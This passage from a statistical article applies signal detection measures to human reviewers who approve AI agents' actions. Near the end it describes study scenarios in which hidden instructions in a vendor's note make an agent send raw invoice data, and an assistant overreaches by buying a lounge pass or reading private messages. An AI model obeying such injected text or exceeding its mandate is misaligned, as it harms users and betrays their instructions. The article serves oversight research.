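P(flag) = Φ(α + βU + γR + δUR + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢU + u₂ᵢR + u₃ᵢUR + vⱼ)

The term u₀ᵢ lets reviewers differ in how readily they flag safe cases, and u₁ᵢ lets them differ in discrimination. The next two terms let the report affect reviewers differently, which matters when the same people work before and after it. Omitting them means assuming that everyone reacts identically, and the standard errors will be too small if they don't. The last term, vⱼ, lets some cases be more alarming than others. These terms are called random effects because the model treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates their spreads.

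Case effects also change the meaning of β slightly. In the simple model, differences among cases help make each hump wide. In the multilevel model, vⱼ accounts for those differences, so β is measured relative to the remaining variation and is larger than the simple model's d'. If the case effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, a β of 1.53 corresponds to a d' of about 1.37 for the same reviewer facing a random mix of cases. Values of d' from the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable.

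Many researchers instead calculate d' and c separately for each person and then compare the averages. In three sets of simulations in *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses*, this approach distorted both measures and too often found differences that weren't there. The corrections for hit and false-alarm rates of 0 and 1 were part of the problem. A multilevel model usually needs no such correction, because it uses the other reviewers' data to help estimate d' and c for a reviewer with few cases. It therefore also avoids a dispute over which correction to use. Hautus's simulations favoured adding half a case to every count, but Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, changed only the extreme counts, citing an objection that Hautus had simulated unrealistically extreme thresholds.

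Separate calculations are also unreliable when one condition has far more cases than the other. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, simulated 5,000 experiments in which every participant had a true d' of 2.56, but half of them judged 20 cases of each kind and half judged 80. The group with fewer cases had a significantly higher average d' in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance should produce 2.5%. An organisation would face the same problem if it compared a year of seeded cases from before an incident with two weeks of cases from after it.

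Free software can fit these models. *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* comes with a package for the statistical language R, and *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a step-by-step tutorial for a Bayesian version.

### Why changes in threshold are easier to detect

Because hit and false-alarm rates come from different cases, their chance errors are unrelated if the decisions are independent. The variance of d' is then the sum of the variances of z(H) and z(F), as Miller explains. The other measure, c, is minus half the sum of the same two numbers. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so:

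Var(d') = Var[z(H)] + Var[z(F)]

Var(c) = ¼ {Var[z(H)] + Var[z(F)]}

The variance of d' is four times that of c, so the standard error of d' is exactly twice that of c. This ratio holds for any number of cases, and for changes in d' and c over time as well as for single estimates.

Moving the threshold affects the data more than moving the humps apart by the same distance. If the threshold moves by 0.3, z(H) and z(F) both change by 0.3. If the humps move 0.3 further apart while their midpoint stays fixed, z(H) rises by 0.15 and z(F) falls by 0.15.

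A standard approximation for the variance of z(P) is P(1 − P)/(Nφ²), where P is the observed rate, N is the number of cases it is based on, and φ is the height of the bell curve at z(P). Suero and colleagues found that this approximation can badly overestimate the variance in some conditions, and they recommend Miller's exact calculation. With 100 cases of each kind and moderate rates, the two methods give nearly the same result.

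For the reviewer who only became stricter, c changed by −0.52 (standard error 0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.80 to −0.25) and d' changed by −0.02 (standard error 0.28, 95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.52). These data are good evidence that the threshold moved but poor evidence that discrimination stayed the same, because the interval for d' includes an improvement as large as that of the reviewer who did get better at detection.

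Suppose that a report truly raises d' by 0.3 and lowers c by 0.3, with the same standard errors as above. A conventional significance test would detect the change in threshold about 58% of the time and the change in discrimination about 19% of the time. Nearly half of such studies would find a significant change in c and no significant change in d'. It would be wrong to conclude from that result that the threshold moved and discrimination did not. Estimating d' as precisely as c would require four times as many cases.

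Samara's tutorial, for example, compares two groups in simulated data and gives a 95% interval of −0.80 to 0.49 for the difference in d' and −0.04 to 0.64 for the difference in c. The first interval is almost twice as wide as the second, and both include zero. The tutorial nonetheless concludes that the groups differ in threshold and not in discrimination. The conclusion is correct because Samara built the data that way, but the intervals alone would not justify it.

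In a multilevel model the ratio need not be exactly two, because the two-to-one result describes only the chance error from having a limited number of cases. When thresholds vary between reviewers, their hit and false-alarm rates rise and fall together, which makes the average c less certain without making d' less certain. If an incident report affects reviewers' thresholds very differently, the average change in c could even be harder to estimate than the change in d'.

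*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats a language model's refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and its refusal of a safe one as a false alarm, then fits separate linear models to d' and c. A significant effect on c and a non-significant one on d' would not establish that the prompts affect bias more than discriminability. An interval for the difference between the two effects would be better evidence. Researchers would also have to decide how to put the effects on a comparable scale, perhaps by replacing c with 2c, which has the same standard error as d' when hits and false alarms are independent. To claim that discrimination did not change, they would need to decide in advance how large a change would matter and then show that the interval for the effect on d' excludes changes that large.

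### Thresholds that move from case to case or week to week

The models above give each reviewer one threshold before the report and one after it. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, challenge the assumption that a person's threshold does not vary randomly. If a reviewer's threshold varies randomly from case to case, d' shrinks by the same formula as when reviewers with different thresholds are pooled. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, notes that yes-or-no data cannot separate variation in the threshold from variation in the evidence. In such data, a reviewer with an erratic threshold therefore looks the same as one who is worse at telling safe from unsafe.

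Slow movement is easier to identify, because decisions made close together share nearly the same threshold. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, represent the threshold's deviation from its average at decision t as:

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + random noise

When a is close to 1, the threshold drifts away from its average and takes a long time to return. When a is 0, each deviation is unrelated to the last. The analyst includes these deviations in the regression by subtracting xₜ inside the brackets, because a higher threshold makes a flag less likely.

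Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated people with wandering thresholds and analysed them as if the thresholds were fixed. The analysis underestimated d' and showed a tendency to repeat the previous answer that was not in the simulation. Their own method recovered the threshold's movement from as few as 500 decisions per person by analysing everyone together, whereas earlier methods had relied on tens of thousands. Even 500 is a lot of seeded cases, so most organisations would have to settle for one threshold estimate per reviewer per week.

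A threshold may also move in response to events. For example, a reviewer who learns that they passed something dangerous might be stricter with the next few cases. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, examined a popular method for separating such reactions from random drift. A decision can't influence the one before it, so any apparent backward influence must come from drift, and the method subtracts it from the apparent influence on the next decision. This works when the threshold only drifts. But when they simulated subjects who repeated successful choices and did not react to failures, the corrected results wrongly showed the subjects switching after failures. Gupta and Brody recommend modelling the drift and the reactions together.

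Random movement also makes before-and-after comparisons of a single reviewer unreliable. Suppose a reviewer's threshold, c, varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between one week and the next is 0.8. The difference between thresholds four weeks apart then has a standard deviation of about 0.33. A drop of 0.3 in c a month after an incident report is therefore within ordinary variation and is little evidence that the report affected the threshold.

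Averaging over many reviewers reduces the noise from drift if they drift independently, but not if they drift together, for example because the team is overworked or has seen the same news. The model can include a weekly adjustment shared by all reviewers, but it can separate this from the effect of reading the report only if, in the same week, some reviewers have read it and others have not.

Discrimination can also change over time. *Time-evolving psychological processes over repeated decisions* (2019) models both choices and response times. In one of its examples, the ability to tell correct from incorrect responses declined markedly during a session. The paper also found that a model with fixed parameters did not always recover the parameters' average values over time. A model for a study that lasts months should therefore let both β and the threshold vary by week.

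### Cases without an agreed correct answer

These estimates require knowing which cases are unsafe. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why people disagree about whether an AI system's output is safe. Some misunderstand or misapply the instructions, some interpret an ambiguous policy differently, and some have different values. Only the first reason clearly implies that someone missed a correct answer.

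Suppose first that correct answers exist but a random 10% of the labels are wrong, for both safe and unsafe cases. A reviewer with true hit and false-alarm rates of 0.70 and 0.20 would appear to have rates of 0.65 and 0.25, and d' would fall from 1.37 to 1.06. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI models that handle images as well as text, makes a similar calculation for a gap between two scores. If a proportion ε of the labels is swapped at random, the expected gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so it can only shrink. However, errors that depend on the score could enlarge it. Similarly, if the experts who label the cases are misled by the same things as the reviewers, the reviewers will seem better than they are.

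Several models need no labels and use only the pattern of agreement between reviewers. In Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, each case is either safe or unsafe, but nobody knows which, and each reviewer has their own hit rate and false-alarm rate. The analyst starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the base rate of unsafe cases and each reviewer's two rates. Bayes' rule then gives each case a new probability of being unsafe. The analyst uses these probabilities to improve the estimates of the rates, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. The analyst can then convert each reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates into a d' and a c.

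The result can differ sharply from a majority vote. Suppose 5% of cases are unsafe, and three reviewers each have a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. If exactly two of them flag a case, it has only about a 19% probability of being unsafe. If all three flag it, the probability is 69%.

The model assumes that reviewers make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed, and that no unsafe case is harder to spot than another. It also assumes that reviewers mostly do better than chance, because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout would fit the data equally well. With three reviewers, the frequencies of the flag patterns give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate six rates and the base rate, with none left to test the assumptions. Four reviewers give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six for testing them.

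DeCarlo's latent-class signal-detection model, which he has applied to essay grading, keeps the unknown true categories but adds the evidence scale. Each reviewer has one d' and a set of thresholds that divide the scale into ratings. On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per reviewer, compared with eight in Dawid and Skene's model. It needs fewer because it assumes that the evidence has a particular distribution, such as a bell curve with the same spread for safe and unsafe cases. If reviewers only flag or pass, the two models are equivalent, since a d' and a c contain the same information as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The advantage of DeCarlo's model therefore comes from confidence ratings or from having more than two true categories.

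Educational testing has a third approach, designed for examiners who differ in how harshly they mark the same work. In its simplest form, the log odds that reviewer i flags case j are θⱼ − sᵢ, where θⱼ is how dangerous the case appears and sᵢ is the reviewer's threshold. A high s means a severe examiner but a lenient safety reviewer. The model has no true categories, so it can rank reviewers by threshold even when nobody can say where "unsafe" begins, but it can't estimate d'. It assumes that all reviewers order the cases the same way and are equally consistent. Versions that let consistency vary measure how closely a reviewer follows the group's ordering, which may be wrong.

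These severity models also need overlap in cases or reviewers. Adding the same amount to every θ and every s changes none of the predictions, so only differences between reviewers are meaningful. If a whole team becomes stricter after an incident report and also gets new cases, the model fits equally well if the team hasn't changed and the new cases are more alarming. To separate these explanations, either some cases must appear in both periods and be judged by people who don't remember them, or some reviewers must not have read the report.

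None of the three models properly describes a reviewer who consistently applies a different policy from everyone else. To capture such differences, Oesterling and colleagues predict each annotator's labels from a list of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, that a text may contain. Their models predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. Fitting such a model to a reviewer's labels from before and after an incident report might show that the reviewer had begun to flag anything that mentions deletion, which a change in c would not reveal.

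Mistakes that all the reviewers share are the most serious problem for models fitted without labels. If ten reviewers with the rates given above all pass a case, Dawid and Skene's model gives a probability of about three in a million that the case is unsafe. If they all passed it because none of them knew what the command does, that probability is meaningless, and adding more reviewers who also don't know would only lower it.

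Such a mistake can even reverse the apparent effect of an incident report. Suppose that 20 of 100 unsafe commands are of a harmless-looking kind that every reviewer passes. The model will count them as safe. One reviewer then reads a report that explains the danger and begins to catch 15 of the 20, while colleagues who have not read it go on passing them:

| | True d' | Estimated d' | True c | Estimated c |
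|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1.37 | 2.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| After the report | 1.88 | 1.70 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

The reviewer has learned something useful, but the model counts the 15 new catches as false alarms, so its estimates show the reviewer becoming stricter and worse at telling safe from unsafe. Conversely, if most of the team read a misleading report and began flagging a harmless command, the model could relabel that command as unsafe and count a miss against each reviewer who still passed it.

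The data on agreement may not reveal either error. Analysts can address this by including some cases whose answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by running the command on a disposable copy of the system and seeing what it deletes. They can then treat the true categories of those cases as known and let the model estimate the rest. This protects only against the kinds of shared mistakes that the known cases include.

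## When the measures mislead

In the standard model, a reviewer who only becomes stricter keeps the same d', because the model assumes that evidence from safe and unsafe cases has the same spread. If the spreads differ, a change in threshold also changes d'. Reviewers who have only become more suspicious after an incident report can then seem to have become worse (or better) at telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

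### Unequal spreads

Airport security officers do a job quite like AI review. They look at an X-ray image of a bag and decide within seconds whether to send it for further search. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 officers judged 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item such as a gun, knife or bomb. Half of these items came from the airport's own training system, and the rest were new to the officers. For two blocks of images, the officers decided as they would at work. For the other two, they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless.

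Ten of the 31 officers hardly changed how often they flagged bags, so the researchers left them out, which they acknowledge might have biased the sample. The other 21 became much stricter:

| | Known items, normal | Known items, strict | New items, normal | New items, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| d' | 2.25 | 2.01 | 1.63 | 1.27 |
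| A' | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| d_a | 2.03 | 2.08 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| A_g | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.799 | 0.793 |

A' estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates, and A_g calculates it by joining the points from confidence ratings with straight lines. The measure d_a is a version of d' that allows for unequal spreads. Both d' and A' fell significantly for both kinds of item, while d_a and A_g did not change significantly.

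A sample of 21 people is too small to prove that discrimination stayed the same, but a real loss would be hard to explain. The officers took longer under the strict instruction (an average of 11.2 seconds instead of 6.8 for harmless bags they correctly passed), which should have helped them if it had any effect. Eye tracking also showed no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item.

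This is probably because prohibited items vary a lot in how easy they are to recognise, which makes the unsafe distribution wider than the safe one. Unsafe AI actions may well vary in the same way, from a command that plainly wipes a disk to one that leaks a password through an ordinary-looking web request.

To see what this does to d', let s be the standard deviation of the evidence from safe cases divided by the standard deviation of the evidence from unsafe ones. Measure evidence in units of the safe cases' standard deviation, and suppose that the average unsafe case is a distance m above the average safe one. A threshold at a distance t above the average safe case then gives z(F) = −t and z(H) = s(m − t). Combining the two:

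z(H) = sm + s·z(F)

On a graph of z(H) against z(F), this is a straight line with slope s. The quantity z(H) − s·z(F) equals sm wherever the reviewer puts the threshold, so it can serve as a measure of discrimination. The usual version rescales it:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

The scaling factor expresses the distance between the averages in units of the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. When s is less than 1, d' equals sm − (1 − s)·z(F), so d' falls as the reviewer flags more of the safe cases.

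Suppose the zROC slope s is 0.6 and a reviewer has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The reviewer reads an incident report, learns nothing from it, but starts flagging more readily, so the rates rise to 0.836 and 0.30. Then d' falls from 1.81 to 1.50, while d_a stays at 1.57. An organisation that relied on d' would wrongly conclude that the report had made the reviewer less sensitive.

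The error can also go the other way. If safe cases vary more than unsafe ones, s is above 1 and d' rises as the reviewer becomes stricter. With s at 1.25, the same increase in false alarms would raise d' by about 0.19, and a report that only made the reviewer stricter would seem to have improved their ability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Most of the baggage studies that Sterchi and colleagues review found slopes of about 0.5 to 0.6, but one study's results suggest a slope above 1.

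A larger study makes this problem worse, because it has more power to detect the spurious difference. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, gave 960 people two memory tests in which they had to say which words they had studied earlier. Half of the words in each test were old, but the instructions implied that the share was about 30% in one test and 70% in the other. This moved people's thresholds and left the ROC curves for the two tests overlapping. The researchers then repeatedly divided the participants at random into smaller "experiments" and counted how many found a significant difference in discrimination. A sound measure should find one about 5% of the time:

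| People per experiment | False differences with d' | False differences with d_a |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.8% | 4.7% |
| 48 | 23.7% | 6.1% |
| 96 | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| 192 | 79.0% | 14.6% |

The average slope here was 0.80, and even this fairly mild inequality of variance can seriously distort the results. In simulations with the same slope, Levi and colleagues found that the false-positive rate for d' reached 100% with 100 people and 256 trials per condition, at least when the threshold moved by half a standard deviation or more. Repeating such a study would therefore reproduce the error.

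The results for d_a are better, but they still show excess errors in large samples. Levi and colleagues attribute these errors to imprecise slopes, which they calculated separately for each person from at most five points. They suggest a stricter significance level, such as 2.5% for about 100 people. More trials per person should also help, though they have shown this only in simulations.

Comparisons between types of case need extra care. An organisation might ask whether a report about deleted files improved discrimination more for deletions than for network requests. If s is 0.6 and the report raises z(F) by 0.8 for deletions and 0.3 for network requests, d' will fall by 0.32 and 0.12 respectively, even if the reviewer judges both as well as before. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018) used simulations to study such comparisons in *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*,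 and pointed out that each measure implies a different relationship between hits and false alarms.

Not everyone agrees that d_a is the right replacement for d'. In MathPsych's *Memory I* (2025), a set of conference abstracts, Meyer-Grant, Singmann and Harding propose replacing the bell curves with the skewed distribution that describes the smallest of many random values. Their index of discrimination, g', needs only one hit rate (H) and one false-alarm rate (F). Under that distribution, g' = ln(−ln F) − ln(−ln H). For the reviewer whose d' fell from 1.81 to 1.50, g' goes from 1.86 to 1.91, so both d_a and g' show little change in discrimination in this example.

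The best remedy is to collect confidence ratings and estimate s from them. This requires points spread out along the curve, so it works poorly for reviewers who flag nearly every unsafe case, as some language models do. The regression in the previous section also assumes equal spreads, but a version that uses ratings can estimate the ratio of the spreads as an extra coefficient.

If there are no confidence ratings, Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating d_a twice, with slopes of 0.5 and 1, and checking whether the conclusion holds for both. Often it doesn't. In the earlier example, a reviewer went from rates of 0.70 and 0.20 to rates of 0.85 and 0.38. With a slope of 1, d_a barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.34, which suggests the reviewer had only become stricter. With a slope of 0.5, it rose from 1.20 to 1.50, which suggests the reviewer had also become better at discriminating. That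 reviewer's confidence ratings from before the report support a slope of 1, but a record of only flags and passes would not show which slope to use.

A slope of 0.5 is also implausible for very difficult cases. It implies that a reviewer with a low enough threshold would flag safe cases more often than unsafe ones, and when discrimination is poor, people might actually use such thresholds. Sterchi and colleagues therefore think the slope probably approaches 1 as cases become harder.

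### What a change in c can't tell you

Even when the spreads are equal, a change in c shows only that the threshold has moved relative to the evidence. An incident report might make a reviewer flag commands on a weaker impression of danger, without changing how dangerous any command looks. Or it might make every command that mentions deletion look more dangerous, while the reviewer still flags only those that look very dangerous. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that these two changes can produce identical data.

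Their main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. Suppose people judge whether a line is long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). They answer "long" if it looks longer than 6 cm, and the length they perceive varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. They call 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones long. If outward tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer, those rates rise to 93% and 43%. Without the illusion, people who lowered their threshold from 6 cm to 5.2 cm would produce the same rates. In both cases d' stays at 1.67 and c falls from 0 to −0.67.

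Since c gives the threshold's position relative to the two humps, moving both humps to the right changes c just as moving the threshold to the left does. Witt and colleagues criticise several studies for overlooking this. In one, people watched two objects meet and reported whether the objects bounced off each other or passed through. A sound at the moment of contact changed c but not d', and the researchers concluded that the sound affected people's decisions and not what they saw. The data are equally consistent with the sound making people see more bounces.

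Witt and colleagues allow an exception for experiments in which the "no signal" trials contain nothing. A change in how the signal looks can't affect those trials, so it moves only the signal hump and shows up in d'. They conclude that a change in c must then come from the decision. That doesn't hold for c as defined here, which also falls when only the signal hump moves to the right. In any case, the exception is of little use for AI review, because even a safe command has features that can look alarming.

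A reviewer stops the same safe commands whether deletions look worse or the reviewer has become less tolerant, so for some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. It does matter for choosing a remedy. A reviewer who has become less tolerant may only need an instruction about how much evidence to require, while one who now sees harmless deletions as dangerous may need examples of harmless deletions.

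One way to investigate is to measure how things look to people separately from what they decide. Gao, Chen and Rahnev (2024), in *Dynamics of sensory and decisional biases in perceptual decision making*, used an illusion in which normal faces look grotesque when they appear in quick succession. In their first experiment, 27 people saw either a series of 15 pairs of faces or a single pair, and judged whether a face in the last pair had really been distorted. At first, they said "distorted" much more readily after a series than after a single pair. By the last three of ten blocks, the difference had disappeared.

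Fading of the illusion does not seem to explain this, because another 20 people, who saw only normal faces and rated how distorted they looked, found the illusion as strong at the end as at the beginning. Gao and colleagues conclude that people had learned to discount what they saw. If so, c can look normal because two biases cancel out. Discrimination also improved slightly in the illusion condition, which complicates the result, but a repeat with upside-down faces found the same change in bias without that difference.

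An AI company could similarly ask reviewers to rate how dangerous some commands look, without deciding whether to stop them. Higher ratings after an incident report would suggest that the commands now looked more dangerous to reviewers, but the reviewers might instead have started using the rating scale differently.

Another approach is to compare two kinds of case. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts*, a paper on animal experiments, explains that two conditions can separate the biases if researchers know how the biases in one relate to those in the other. For example, after reviewers read a report about deletions, an organisation could show them a shuffled mix of deletion commands and network requests. If c fell equally for both, reviewers probably became more willing to flag in general. If it fell only for deletions, a general shift couldn't explain the change, but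 reviewers might still have decided to be stricter about deletions in particular. Ruling that out would require a reason to believe that they apply one threshold to everything.

It can also be a mistake to treat a change in bias only as something to eliminate. *Who's afraid of response bias?*, a paper on consciousness research, argues that a fixation on avoiding threshold effects can mislead researchers. In a study of drift, the change in c is itself a result, and the extra measurements help to explain it.

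### A different mix of cases

A change in the share of unsafe cases affects d' and c only if reviewers respond to it, for example by moving their thresholds. A change in the kinds of safe and unsafe cases can affect both measures directly. In the X-ray experiment, officers working normally caught 79% of the items they knew from training and 58% of the new ones, with the same 9% false-alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer has these rates, and that familiar dangers make up three quarters of the unsafe cases in January but only one quarter in February:

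| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, mostly familiar dangers | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.98 | 0.35 |
| February, mostly new dangers | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.68 | 0.50 |

The reviewer seems to have become both less discriminating and more lenient, but treats each kind of case exactly as before.

A change in the mix of safe cases can make a reviewer seem stricter. Suppose a reviewer flags 70% of unsafe commands, 10% of ordinary safe ones and 40% of safe ones that look suspicious. After an incident, the developer starts sending more borderline commands to human reviewers, and the suspicious-looking ones rise from 10% to 40% of the safe commands. The false-alarm rate rises from 0.13 to 0.22, d' falls from 1.65 to 1.30 and c falls from 0.30 to 0.12. An incident report that made the reviewer nervous might have a similar effect, but here the new mix of commands would produce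 these changes even if the reviewer had never read the report.

Seeded cases prevent this if the organisation draws the cases for both periods at random from one pool. If the cases have already been reviewed, analysts can calculate the hit and false-alarm rates for each type of case and combine them using the same mix of types for both periods. This works only for the types they recorded, and only if each type is about as difficult in both periods.

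### A different policy

Organisations often rewrite their rules after an incident, and they may do so in the same week that they circulate the report. Suppose that a reviewer judges 100 unsafe and 100 safe commands before the incident, flagging 70 of the unsafe ones and 20 of the safe ones. The safe ones include 20 deletions of files that have no backup, of which the reviewer flags four. A new policy then classifies such deletions as unsafe. The reviewer follows it and flags 14 of the 20 in a second, equivalent test, but treats everything else as before. The apparent result depends on which policy the analyst uses to score the decisions:

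| Policy used for scoring | d' before | d' after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy for both periods | 1.37 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| New policy for both periods | 1.14 | 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Policy in force at the time | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The reviewer seems to have become stricter whichever policy is used for scoring, but less discriminating when scored by the old policy and more discriminating when scored by the new one. Scoring each period by the policy in force at the time is the fairest way to measure how well the reviewer did the job, but it can hide a real change in the reviewer if the new policy makes the cases easier or harder.

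A safer test of drift uses only the cases that both policies classify the same way. In this example, those are 100 unsafe and 80 safe commands. The reviewer flags 70 of the unsafe commands and 16 of the safe ones in both periods, so neither rate has changed. This test won't help if the new policy only tells reviewers to flag whenever they are in doubt. That instruction doesn't change the correct answers, but it is meant to move the threshold, as in the X-ray experiment. To separate the instruction's effect from the report's, an organisation would have to give some reviewers the new policy before they see the report.

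### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors can lower d' much more when unsafe cases are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 commands are unsafe, and a reviewer flags 70% of those and 20% of the safe ones. The experts who provide the reference labels identify every unsafe command but mislabel 2% of the safe ones as unsafe. These 19 mislabelled commands make up more than a quarter of the 69 labelled unsafe. The measured hit rate falls to 0.56, d' falls from 1.37 to 1.00 and c rises from 0.16 to 0.34. In a test with 100 commands of each kind, the same error rate would reduce d' only to 1.34.

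Experts' labels can also shift along with reviewers' judgments. The reviewer who became stricter after an incident report now flags 85 of 100 unsafe commands and 38 of 100 safe ones. If the experts have read the same report, the same things may alarm them, and they might now label 20 of those 38 safe commands as unsafe. The reviewer would then appear to have caught 105 of 120 unsafe commands and stopped only 18 of 80 safe ones, which gives a d' of 1.91, up from 1.37 before the report. The shared alarm would look like a large improvement in discrimination, and the reviewer's agreement with the experts would seem to confirm it.

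To avoid this, an organisation can settle the labels for its seeded cases before anyone reads the report. If it needs to label ordinary cases afterwards, the same experts should judge cases from both periods in a shuffled order, without knowing when each case arose or what the reviewer decided. This stops a change in the experts' standards from affecting one period more than the other, though it doesn't make the standards correct. When unsafe cases are rare, having a second expert check every case labelled unsafe is also worthwhile, since a few mistakes there can distort the measures most.

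## Experiments with people reviewing AI outputs

Many studies of human oversight report only the share of AI mistakes that people caught or only their overall accuracy, which isn't enough to separate discrimination from threshold. The studies that report more differ in how they define a hit. In some, it means accepting good advice from an AI system, which is a correct pass in the terms used here. Below, a flag always means deciding against the AI system's output. Few of the studies report d' and c on that basis, so most of the values below are recalculated from their published counts and percentages.

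### Approving an agent's actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent. Many of the bad actions looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request to earlier steps.

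Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The plain prompt briefly described the action. The detailed prompt added its exact settings, such as the file and recipient. The log also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order. The consequence view contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to judge whether this broke the user's instructions.

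Hossain and colleagues report approvals rather than d' and c, but both measures follow from their counts:

| Interface | Unsafe requests flagged (of 120) | Safe requests flagged (of 120) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 54 | 10 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 68 | 12 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 81 | 15 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence view | 91 | 17 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones with the consequence view than with the plain prompt, and they were also stricter. Their accuracy was 81% with the consequence view and 68% with the plain prompt. Under the equal-variance model, the change in strictness (c) alone would have raised accuracy to 73%, and the change in sensitivity (d') alone to 75%. The interface probably improved both, but accuracy alone would not have shown them as separate improvements.

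The criterion c, which is measured from the halfway point between the average safe and unsafe requests, fell by 0.57. Nearly half of that fall came from the halfway point moving. Measured from the average safe request, the threshold fell by 0.31, and this figure depends on a rise in false alarms from 10 to 17.

If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the plain prompt and the consequence view would be −0.02 to 1.06 for d' and −0.84 to −0.30 for c. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made 12 decisions. The evidence for better discrimination is stronger if unsafe requests vary more than safe ones, as prohibited items do in baggage screening. With a slope of 0.5, d_a rises from 0.72 to 1.57, and the corresponding interval for the difference excludes zero.

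The comparison between the log and the consequence view is much less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The differences of 0.17 in d' and −0.16 in c are well within chance variation. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

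These figures also treat each group of 20 people as a single reviewer, which probably understates how well individuals discriminated. If thresholds within each group had a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical person's d' would be about 1.4 with the plain prompt and 2.0 with the consequence view. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media. The paper does not describe their assignment to interfaces as random, and it describes the analyses as exploratory.

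The gain in discrimination is unsurprising, because people with the plain prompt often lacked the facts they needed. Here, d' measures the reviewer and the display together. An incident report gives a reviewer facts about an old case but none about the current one, so it might have a very different effect.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a similar test with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

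In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. They stopped 59.7% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions, so d' was 1.81 and c was 0.66. "Unsafe" here means only that nobody had asked for the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Without that action, d' is 2.02 and c is 0.55. Some of the apparent misses were therefore probably disagreements with Yan's standard rather than failures to notice overreach.

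People using ordinary approval prompts were lenient in both experiments. Given how common bad actions were, their thresholds would suit someone who considers stopping a good action two to three times as bad as allowing a bad one. They would equally suit someone who gives both errors the same weight but expects fewer bad actions than there were. Neither experiment involved real money or data, which may have made misses seem less serious.

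Automation complicates these calculations in Yan's other groups. For 44 people, a language model approved eight of the required actions and sent the other ten actions to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. This arrangement blocked 53.9% of the overreach and 3.1% of the required actions. Those rates give a d' of 1.96, which seems better than the 1.81 for people who decided on every action themselves.

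But the people in this group judged only three required actions each, and stopped 11.4% of them. Their own d' was about 1.3. This doesn't show that automation made them worse at the job, because the model had probably already passed the required actions that were easiest to recognise as safe. An organisation that screens actions before a person reviews them should calculate the person's rates only from the cases that person sees, and expect those cases to be harder.

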